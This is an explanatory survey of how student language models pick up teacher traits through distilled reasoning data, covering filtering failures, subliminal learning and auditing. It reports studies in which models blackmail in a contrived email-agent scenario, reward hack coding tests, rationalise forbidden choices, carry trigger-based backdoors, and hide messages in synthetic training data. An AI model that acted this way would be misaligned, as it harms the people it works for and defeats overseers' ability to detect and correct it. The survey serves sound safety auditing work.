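# Auditing Synthetic Reasoning Data for Hidden Traits Passed to Student Models

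## What is reasoning distillation, and what can go wrong in its data?

Reasoning distillation improves a language model's ability to solve multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, by training it on solutions that another model has written out in full. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The method can work with little data and training time. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly released model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 1,000 solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

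A student may also pick up its teacher's traits, partly because of how the training works. A trait is any stable tendency of a model, such as a preference for certain products, a habit of flattering the user, or a willingness to deceive. A developer who wanted the student to learn only mathematics may never find out that it has picked up a trait too.

### One problem and its trace

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is everything a teacher model writes before its answer. For example, a teacher asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5 might begin by restating the question. It might then note that the remainders for successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder must be 1. It might also check that 7⁴, which is 2401, leaves 1, and write "Good" before giving its answer.

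A developer collects thousands of such questions with their traces and answers, and picks a base model, the set of weights from which the student will start. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts those weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Write x for the question and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the trace and answer. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

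L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the teacher's next token, given the question and all that the teacher wrote before it.

This sum does not measure correctness. Suppose that before training the student gives the final "1" a probability of 90% and the remark "Good" a probability of 2%. The answer then adds about 0.11 to the loss, and the remark adds about 3.9, roughly 37 times as much. Training pushes the student hardest where it differs most from the teacher, whether or not the difference matters to the mathematics.

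Real teachers differ in many ways that have no such bearing. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), most models open a solution by restating the problem, while Google's Gemma 4 series and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 series start solving it immediately. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The teacher GLM-5.2 wrote a median of 2,821 tokens of thinking, and its student wrote 2,936. Skill carried over much less faithfully. Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, with 27.0 points on the benchmark CL-bench, but it produced the weakest student, with 19.7. *WorkFactory* (2026) found that GLM-5.3 made more software tool calls than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same training tasks, and that its student made more calls than DeepSeek's student on new tasks. These habits are harmless, but the training loss would be computed the same way for a harmful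 one.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trains its students with LoRA and includes the token that ends a response in the loss, so the students also learn to imitate where the teacher stops.

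### Text, probabilities and the student's own writing

Training a student on a teacher's text requires only the teacher's output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Distill models this way. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the company generated 600,000 traces with its R1 model and fine-tuned a series of Qwen and Llama students on them, without reinforcement learning.

The teacher's token probabilities hold more information than its text. The text of the example shows that the teacher wrote "1", while the probabilities also show how likely 2, 3 and 4 were at that point. Zhang (2026) notes in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that SFT has a single correct token as its target at each position, whereas a teacher's distribution also exposes alternatives and uncertainty. To use that distribution, a developer needs access to the teacher's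 internals or at least to its numerical outputs.

The two methods are closely related. Let q be the teacher's distribution. Averaged over many texts drawn from q, the SFT loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Each text is only a noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities, but with enough text, SFT moves the student towards the teacher's whole way of responding to those questions, including any trait that shows up there.

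In both cases the student trains on text it did not write, but when used, it must continue from its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution while the teacher scores each token. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's, and the sum is over the vocabulary at each position. The loss is large where the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives little probability.

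Recent models mix these methods. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models first on teachers' text and then to match a larger model's token scores on the students' own responses. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. The loss is a weighted sum, Σₖ wₖ D(p ‖ qₖ), with one term for each teacher. DeepSeek computed it over the full vocabulary because estimates from single sampled tokens made training unstable. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the other models trained with on-policy distillation. It also describes self-distillation in Cursor's Composer 2.5, where the teacher is the same model with a hint in its context. NVIDIA used distillation in pretraining too, training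 both models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) for a trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as teacher.

The distillation method affects both what an auditor can inspect and which traits reach the student. When a student trains on the teacher's text, people can read, search and filter that text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's influence lies in numbers attached to it, so a filter on the words can catch much less. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. These teachers refused to answer almost every time the trigger appeared. Students that learned from the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students that learned from the token probabilities could inherit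 substantially more.

Another reason to watch the newer pipelines is that their specialist teachers are usually checkpoints of the same base model as the student, according to Hugging Face's overview. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait, is much weaker between different models than within one.

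### The public supply of traces

DeepSeek published its distilled models but not the traces, and within weeks other groups had begun making and releasing their own. Three of the best-known sets appear below, with download figures compiled in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how an outsider could tamper with such data.

| Dataset | Teacher | Size according to its makers | Check on answers | Downloads per month |
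|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 questions | Answer matching for maths, unit tests for code | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | DeepSeek-R1 | 220,000 problems | Rule-based checker, then a model as judge | 14,000 |
| s1K | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 questions | None required; 53.6% judged correct | 2,000 |

The same list shows NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning with 5.7 million rows and 12,000 monthly downloads, and a medical set with 90,000 rows and 6,000 monthly downloads. These counts change over time. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker* collection page has also shown 111,000 downloads for the 114k set, and Open R1's *OpenR1-Math* page has shown 15,100. Those pages list 228,000 and 450,000 rows, about double the sizes the makers give, probably because the site counts overlapping versions of the same data. Downloads are also a loose measure of influence, since an automated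 job may download a file many times and a single download may be used to train a popular model.

### What the quality checks leave out

The makers of these datasets checked them with some care. For OpenR1-Math, Hugging Face's team had R1 generate at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems. A program compared each final answer with the reference, and 55% of the problems had at least one solution that passed. A Llama model, told to compare only final answers, then rechecked a subset of the rejected problems and recovered 28,000 solutions. The team also tried using a scoring model to choose among several correct solutions, but removed the reasoning before scoring. None of these steps assesses the reasoning, which makes up most of what the student will imitate.

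Muennighoff and colleagues filtered their data mainly for format and difficulty. They started with 59,029 questions, dropped those with technical errors, and searched the rest for faults such as references to missing images. They also removed duplicates, questions that overlapped with their tests, and problems that either of two Qwen models could solve. They kept wrong answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning.

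Later experiments make that choice look less odd. *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, published by Bespoke Labs and written by some of the people behind OpenThoughts-114k, had warned that keeping traces with wrong answers can harm performance. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically. They generated 63,200 answers, applied one filter at a time, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. No filter gave a clear improvement over training on everything, and the project did not filter the answers in its next dataset, which has 1.2 million examples. A developer who judges a dataset only by benchmark scores therefore has little reason to run even the simplest check.

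A correct answer does not guarantee that a given student can use the trace. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first quarter, half or three quarters of correct solutions and let them finish. A student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion parameters did so 91.9% of the time.

A correct answer also reveals nothing about the teacher's character. *Imprinting* (2026) used three versions of a teacher: one ordinary, one inclined to accept harmful requests, and one inclined to avoid harm. All three answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every version had solved and took a correct response from each, so the three datasets have identical questions and only correct answers. None of the data contains a harmful request or a refusal. All three datasets pass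 an answer check, and format checks and duplicate searches aren't designed to tell them apart. Any differences between them are in the wording and the choice of steps.

### Three sources of trouble

In the simplest case, the teacher has a trait that its developers have not noticed, or have noticed but not thought to look for in the training data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives an example in which a Gemini student trained on a larger Gemini model's responses picked up that model's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. Responses from other companies' models to the same prompts did not have this effect. Nobody in this case intends harm or is hiding the trait, but an auditor does not know what to search for.

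Anyone can upload a dataset, including an attacker who hides changes to it. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an attacker who alters some of the traces but leaves every question and final answer unchanged, so the usual check finds nothing wrong. Research on such attacks relies on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test questions on which the planted behaviour appears. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. In a large dataset, even a low false positive rate can mean that many clean traces are flagged. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of 114,000 traces, and a detector catches 80% of the altered traces with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 912 altered traces and 5,643 clean ones, so roughly six of every seven flagged traces are clean.

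The last possibility is that the teacher is itself misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and produces output that serves them. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known trait to test whether a detection method finds it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes one that hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when it infers that it is producing synthetic training data. Ordinary conversations with such a teacher would not reveal this behavior. A developer who generates every trace in-house, and so faces no risk from outsiders, would still be exposed to this one.

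## Which traits have students picked up from their teachers' traces?

The student that doubted the year was 2026 comes from a June 2026 study in which Google DeepMind traced three unwanted traits of its Gemini models, which nobody had planted, back to the models' training data. The study is an informal research update with preliminary results. It follows Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not extend that conclusion to other model families. If that conclusion holds for Gemini, the natural way to fix an unwanted trait is to remove the SFT examples that show it. The team found that this often works surprisingly poorly and investigated why.

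The three traits were date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion. To measure date confusion, the researchers gave a model 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026. A grading model counted the responses in which the model doubted the date, either in its thinking or in its answer. The blackmail test was a modified version of a contrived scenario from the AI company Anthropic. A model working as a company's email agent comes across compromising information about an employee, and the score is the share of runs in which it uses that information as a threat. For negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a grading model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

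### Same prompts, different teachers

The team's method, which it calls post-training diffing, starts with two complete training pipelines, one that produces a model with the trait and one that produces a model without it. The pipelines differ in their base models, prompts and responses, so the researchers change each of these separately to see when the trait disappears. They used the pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash, which has all three traits after SFT, and Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

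The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and assembled four sets of responses to them. One was Olmo's original set, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each of which answered every prompt once. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The student and the prompts were the same every time, so apart from training noise, any difference between the resulting models must come from the responses.

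Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses but largely went away with Olmo's original responses. The Kimi and GLM responses differed from Gemini's in the same way, so the result is not peculiar to the Olmo data. Across the three single-teacher sets, students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher, though students showed less date confusion than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

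Blackmail scores need some care because a model can only blackmail someone if it notices the opportunity. Roughly,

P(blackmail) = P(notices) × P(blackmail | notices).

The finished Olmo 3 almost never noticed, so its clean record may reflect limited ability. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but it also blackmailed least often when it did notice. The responses therefore seem to have changed what the student tended to do, not just what it could notice.

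Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which teacher wrote the responses. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining seems to matter too, since Olmo scored much lower than Gemini after both had trained on the same Olmo data. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the effect of the prompts, but tested neither. Gemini's usual prompts may leave open how the model should behave when a user keeps rejecting its work, or some of them may draw frustrated responses from the teacher.

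### Swapping responses and deleting them

The researchers next asked which of the 10,000 responses mattered. As a baseline, they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini responses seemed enough to produce blackmail.

They then guessed at particular subsets. A grading model picked out the prompts on which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date (734 prompts), involved roleplay (540), remarked that the situation might be a simulation (2,327), or contained a refusal (210). Another subset contained the 89 refusals on prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset.

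For most of these subsets, the team tried both swapping the responses and deleting the prompts. When the student trained on Olmo's responses to the 734 date prompts and Gemini's responses to the other 9,266, the date confusion went away. When it trained on only the 9,266 Gemini responses, without the date prompts, the confusion stayed almost unchanged. Gemini's responses to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce the trait even when all the other responses came from Olmo. Gemini's responses to the 540 roleplay prompts were likewise enough to produce blackmail.

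The training loss helps explain why deleting and swapping differ. Write S for the chosen subset, gᵢ for Gemini's response to prompt xᵢ, oᵢ for Olmo's, and ℓ for the loss on one response. Training on all of Gemini's responses minimises

Σ_{i∉S} ℓ(xᵢ, gᵢ) + Σ_{i∈S} ℓ(xᵢ, gᵢ).

Deleting the subset removes the second sum. The student is then no longer trained on prompts like those in S, so it responds to them using whatever it has learned from the rest of Gemini's responses. The team says that when they delete examples of a behaviour, adjacent behaviour "leaks in". Swapping replaces the second sum with Σ_{i∈S} ℓ(xᵢ, oᵢ), which trains the student to respond to those prompts differently.

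Google DeepMind calls these subsets both sufficient and necessary for the traits, but "necessary" is too strong, because the deletion runs produced the traits without any of Gemini's responses to those prompts. A more careful reading is that a few hundred responses from a teacher without the trait can outweigh thousands from a teacher with it, if the few hundred answer the right prompts.

This matters for tracing a trait to its source. Standard methods of training data attribution estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. By that measure, the date prompts would look almost irrelevant, since so many other responses can produce the same trait. Swapping in another teacher's responses also changes the model more than deletion does and keeps the mix of prompts the same, but it requires a second teacher without the trait and a good guess about where to use it. Few auditors would first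 think of a link between blackmail and roleplay. The team's interpretation is that Gemini tends to play roles, and that a student that picks up this tendency will play the blackmailer in scenarios that lend themselves to it.

Blackmail was also much easier to induce than date confusion. Almost all of the other subsets affected blackmail, but none affected date confusion more than the researchers would have expected. Using Gemini's responses for just the 89 WildGuardMix refusals, and Olmo's for everything else, raised the blackmail rate. Those refusals make up less than 1% of the data, and an auditor would probably regard a teacher's refusals as some of its safest output.

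### Which explanations survive?

Google DeepMind began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. One was that pretraining had fixed the traits so firmly that no SFT data could remove them. Two others were that the prompts left the relevant behaviour unspecified, and that certain prompts cause odd generalisation whichever model answers them. In the main experiment, changing only the responses changed date confusion and blackmail, which is evidence against all three explanations for those traits. Explanations based on prompts remain plausible for negative emotion.

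Two more hypotheses come from the persona selection model, the idea that a language model in training infers what sort of assistant would have written all the responses it sees, and then acts as that assistant. In the first, the student learns from SFT that it is Gemini and takes its other traits from pretraining data about Gemini. The team thinks a simple form of this is unlikely, because a single "Gemini-ness" should have moved all three traits together. In the second, the student infers the character from the responses alone, which suggest an assistant with the trait even after filtering.

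That second version is hard to tell apart from plain generalisation, in which the student develops more obvious behaviour from very mild examples that the filter missed. The researchers read the smooth rise of date confusion in the random mixtures as weak evidence for persona-like explanations. But mild examples would also produce a smooth rise as they accumulated, and the researchers say they cannot tell which of the two causes the leakage.

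The team counts its results as evidence against the remaining hypothesis, subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initialisations. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since subliminal learning may still occur between different models, even if it is weaker. Two models from one company may also be more alike than their starting weights suggest, for instance if one learned from the other during pretraining, as some of NVIDIA's models did. The students trained on Kimi and GLM traces don't settle the question either. If traits passed subliminally only between related models, a Gemini student would resemble a Gemini teacher but not Kimi or GLM, which is roughly what happened.

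The subsets are better evidence that the student learned the date confusion from what the responses said. The confusion depended heavily on which 734 prompts Gemini answered, which should hardly have mattered if text unrelated to dates were carrying the trait. The deletion runs are harder to explain this way, because the student became confused about the date from 9,266 responses in which the grading model had found no mention of a date. Those responses may hint at the trait in some way that nobody has identified. Subliminal learning may also have contributed.

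### The open replication

Few outsiders can repeat an experiment on Gemini's base model, but *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes an open replication in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teachers to students even after obvious examples were removed. The replication, also an informal post, used 20,000 prompts drawn from the same distribution as Olmo's and trained the students with LoRA. It paired teachers and students from different model families, so a shared starting point could not easily explain the results.

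| Trait | Teacher | Student | Trained on | Student's score with obvious examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Answers alone | 0.68 out of 10 |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | Reasoning and answers | 26.2% of runs, against 4.7% before training |
| Political censorship | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Answers alone | About 35% of facts denied, against 1% before training |

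The student's negative emotion was mild. Most of these replies scored only 1 or 2, far less intense than the teacher's outbursts. But the student's score was well above that of a control student trained on responses from a Llama model, and longer replies did not explain the gap. The filter had already removed all 1,011 items that scored 1 or more. Combining the flags from several passes of the grading model nearly doubled the number of deletions but lowered the score only to 0.63, within the range of variation between training runs.

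This differs from Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher made little difference to negative emotion. The two studies took their prompts from the same source but used different students, and Gemma 3 27B is one of the models known to be most prone to expressing distress. The original study could have missed the effect because its teachers differed less, or because its Gemini base model already tended to give emotionally negative replies.

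The replication also tested whether a student behaves like Gemma because it has learned to identify itself as Gemma. Removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or a few related names stopped the Qwen student from identifying itself as Gemma, but the student remained just as prone to negative emotion. The pretraining version of the persona explanation therefore looks wrong, at least for this pair of models.

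Blackmail gave the closest match to the original. After training on all of Gemma's responses, the Nemotron student blackmailed in 116 of 450 runs, or 25.8%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's responses to those prompts with ones from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails cut the rate to 8.7%, still above the Qwen model's own 2.0%. However, a first attempt with Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student had produced almost no blackmail, although its teacher blackmailed in nearly every run. The transcripts only weakly supported the obvious explanation, that a base model is not capable enough to carry out the scenario. Nemotron had already had chat training, and nearly all of its blackmail came in a version of the test where the company's plans conflict with the goal the model was given.

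To measure censorship, the graders counted how many documented facts a student actively denied when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A filter for content sensitive in China flagged only 4 of 20,000 responses, yet the Llama student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 44% for its teacher. Adding 660 questions about China raised the student's rate to 48% when the Qwen teacher answered them, and lowered it to about 5% when a more honest model did. The source of the original 35% remains unclear, though responses about politics in general may account for some of it.

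Not every student of a censored teacher becomes censored. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on DeepSeek V4 Flash's financial reasoning. They tested the teacher on 76 pairs of questions, each with a question sensitive in China and a matched control, and found it 45 points more censored on the sensitive ones. The students' level of censorship stayed the same as their original base model's. The researchers work at CTGT, which was promoting its own finance model in the same article, so they had an interest in this outcome. The result is still believable because finance traces contain little information about how the teacher handles politics. By contrast, Olmo's prompts cover a wide range of subjects, and the Llama student had no established behavior of its own to revert to.

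### When the reasoning is worse than the answer

In these experiments the trait shows up in what the student says or does, but a student can also learn a bad way of reasoning. One example is motivated reasoning, in which a model writes plausible justifications for a choice it already favours, even when a rule forbids that choice. Researchers had produced this behaviour with reinforcement learning. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, an informal post published in November, Koghuashvili (2026) asked whether ordinary SFT on such a model's output would pass it on.

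The experiment used two teachers, the original Qwen3.5-9B and a variant whose training made it favour gambles and sometimes rationalise them. Each teacher produced three datasets. The first contained dilemmas in which the model could choose a gamble or a guaranteed option. In the second, a rule required the guaranteed option. The third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Six Qwen3.5-9B students each trained on one dataset, using both the reasoning and the final answers. The original teacher's students served as a comparison, since they saw the same kinds of question answered by a teacher without the taste for gambling.

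Students of the variant became motivated reasoners themselves. The result also held for Gemma 4 12B and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the distilled models described earlier, so it does not depend on a shared base model. According to Koghuashvili, the transfer can happen even with data in which no answer would break a rule, so an auditor looking for violations would find none. The teacher's preference for gambles may still be visible, but choosing a permitted gamble is not a fault, and nothing in the data would link it to a habit of excusing forbidden ones. The finding also means that a developer who avoids reinforcement learning can still end up with a trait that reinforcement learning created in the teacher.

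*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* goes further in separating reasoning from answers. Reward hacking here means writing code to pass a test instead of solving the problem. Each coding task had several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, with an instruction encouraging it to pass the tests by any means. It hacked 28% of the time. The researchers kept 146 solutions, all of them honest, and trained the same model on the reasoning and answers with the instruction removed.

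The student then hacked more often than before on new tasks of the same kind. A control student trained with the instruction left in place hacked less often, as expected after training on honest solutions. A researcher checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the grading model had missed, so mislabelled answers are unlikely to have caused the increase.

The traces suggest what the student had learned. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one trace, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The teacher noted the mistake, considered building a workaround, and then wrote a correct program. This example would pass a check of the program, but the student also trained on the reasoning in which its teacher considered cheating. Most traces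 were less suspicious than this one, and the researchers judged seven of ten picked at random to be innocent.

They also trained other OpenAI models on the same data to see whether the effect was subliminal. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before the training. In every case, though, it ended up higher than when the instruction stayed in the training data. The researchers conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, though a subliminal component might explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself. The fall in the GPT-4.1 models suggests that when a model already hacks often, the honest answers outweigh the suspicious reasoning.

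In the post's most dramatic comparison, training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction included. This comparison is weaker than it looks. One commenter objected that the second student could have learned to hack only when told to, which makes it a poor benchmark. The main finding does not depend on this comparison, but it rests on a single coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the post is another informal one. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a later paper on using the reverse arrangement to reduce misbehaviour, also reports that encouraging misbehaviour during generation and hiding the encouragement during training strongly induces misbehaviour.

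There is little evidence that training on answers alone is safer than training on reasoning traces. In the open replication, negative emotion and censorship both passed to students that saw no reasoning. Google DeepMind does not specify whether its students trained on the teacher's thinking. None of these experiments includes the direct test, which would train two students on the same responses, one with the reasoning and one without. Several readers of the reward-hacking post asked for that comparison, and the post's main author agreed that it would be valuable.

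## Can traces that never show a trait still carry it?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. Their students picked up their teachers' favourite animals from lists of numbers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments also covered code and reasoning traces, and that students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned through all three kinds of data. A filter that searches for signs of the trait would find little or nothing in such data.

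### The standard experiment

The experiment needs a trait that is easy to test, such as a liking for owls. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls. They then ask it to continue short lists of random numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about owls. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in dozens of different wordings and count how often it names the owl. They also train a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, because training on numbers could itself change a model's answers.

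Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 replies per student and confirmed the effect. They also tested preferences for politicians, and a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. The researchers found almost no sign of the preference in the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

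The effect varied widely, however. Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the control to name those animals. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally more weakly than numbers did.

### From number lists to worked maths

At least eight studies from 2026 train student models on number lists. There is much less evidence on worked solutions, and it comes mainly from three studies. The teachers in those three were ordinary chat models with at most 14 billion parameters, which write much shorter solutions than a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1.

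Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave teacher models a favourite animal and had them produce number lists as well as reasoning traces for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They removed traces that had wrong answers or mentioned the animal. The table shows how much the student's probability of naming the animal rose, in percentage points. The figures are averaged over training because the preference often rose and then fell again.

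| Teacher and student | Number lists | Maths traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +13.3 |
| Average | +3.0 | +3.3 |

The averages are nearly equal, but Gemma produces most of the effect for traces, and the other four models average 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B, the model usually used in number-list experiments, was the most susceptible on numbers and the least susceptible on traces, so results from one kind of data don't reliably predict results from the other. The trace result is also less clearly subliminal, because the filter looked for explicit mentions and could have missed subtler hints in the reasoning.

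Askin and colleagues studied a more worrying trait, broad misalignment. They induced it in teacher models by training them on harmful responses in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and then used these teachers to train copies of the original model. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful or untruthful but still coherent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%.

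Students trained by SFT on the teachers' answers to 7,500 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reached 25.6%. On-policy distillation gave 24.5%. Matching the teacher's full token probabilities on its own solutions gave 31.8% in one of the paper's tables and 28.0% in another. Students still reached 21.8% when the text came from MATH's reference answers and the misaligned teacher supplied only its token probabilities.

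Ordinary damage from fine-tuning could explain part of the rise, because the comparison is with the original model and not with a student that learned maths from an aligned teacher. However, aligned teachers made misaligned students safer again on every kind of data the researchers tried, including maths, which suggests that the teacher matters more than the problems. Maths also transmitted misalignment less effectively than everyday requests. SFT students trained on only 1,200 everyday requests, instead of the 7,500 maths problems, reached 57.6% even after a filter had removed visibly misaligned answers.

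In the third study, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on social stereotypes through solutions to maths problems. They found no effect, with no bias score rising by more than 2.5 points. They suggest that a maths solution leaves the teacher too little freedom to express anything else. Askin and colleagues' results show that this explanation cannot be true for every trait. The results may differ because Askin and colleagues trained a broad trait into their teachers' weights, while Cho and colleagues gave theirs a specific stereotype through an instruction. The two groups also used different models and tests, so the cause is unclear.

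### Stories, code and everyday answers

Cho and colleagues got very different results from stories than from code. Their teacher models had weakened safety training and were given an instruction that stated a stereotype about religion, race, gender or poverty. A keyword search and a grading model removed any output that referred to the group concerned, even indirectly. The student models then answered questions from BBQ, a bias test. These questions did not contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer was always "unknown". The bias score multiplies a model's tendency to pick the stereotyped answer by its error rate, and then by 100.

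Training on the stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. These averages use the highest score each student reached during training, so they overstate the increase a developer would see at a randomly chosen point. In the Llama student trained on stories that would not seem odd to a reader, bias against Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. The bias fell slightly when students were trained on stories from teachers that had kept their safety training.

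How much of a teacher's trait reaches the student? König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this for the willingness to answer harmful requests. They weakened the teachers' refusals with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and copies of the original model trained on the answers. The test was 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. If T is the teacher's attack success rate on those requests and S is the student's, the transfer ratio at steering strength a is

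τ(a) = (S(a) − S(0)) / (T(a) − T(0))

where zero means no steering. A ratio of 0 means that none of the change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Steering strength | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
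| Qwen2.5-7B teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed almost as safe as before until their teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing, whereas Qwen students became less safe much sooner. König and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's stronger safety training, though two models are too few to establish that. They also do not show that the transfer was strictly subliminal. They discarded repetitive and broken answers but did not filter for the trait, so a steered teacher's harmless answers might have been visibly more compliant. Nor did they test a random steering direction to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the teacher in any way.

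### Skills and conditional behaviour

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher could pass on something more complicated than a favourite animal, a simple trait that an instruction can produce. The researchers trained one teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%.

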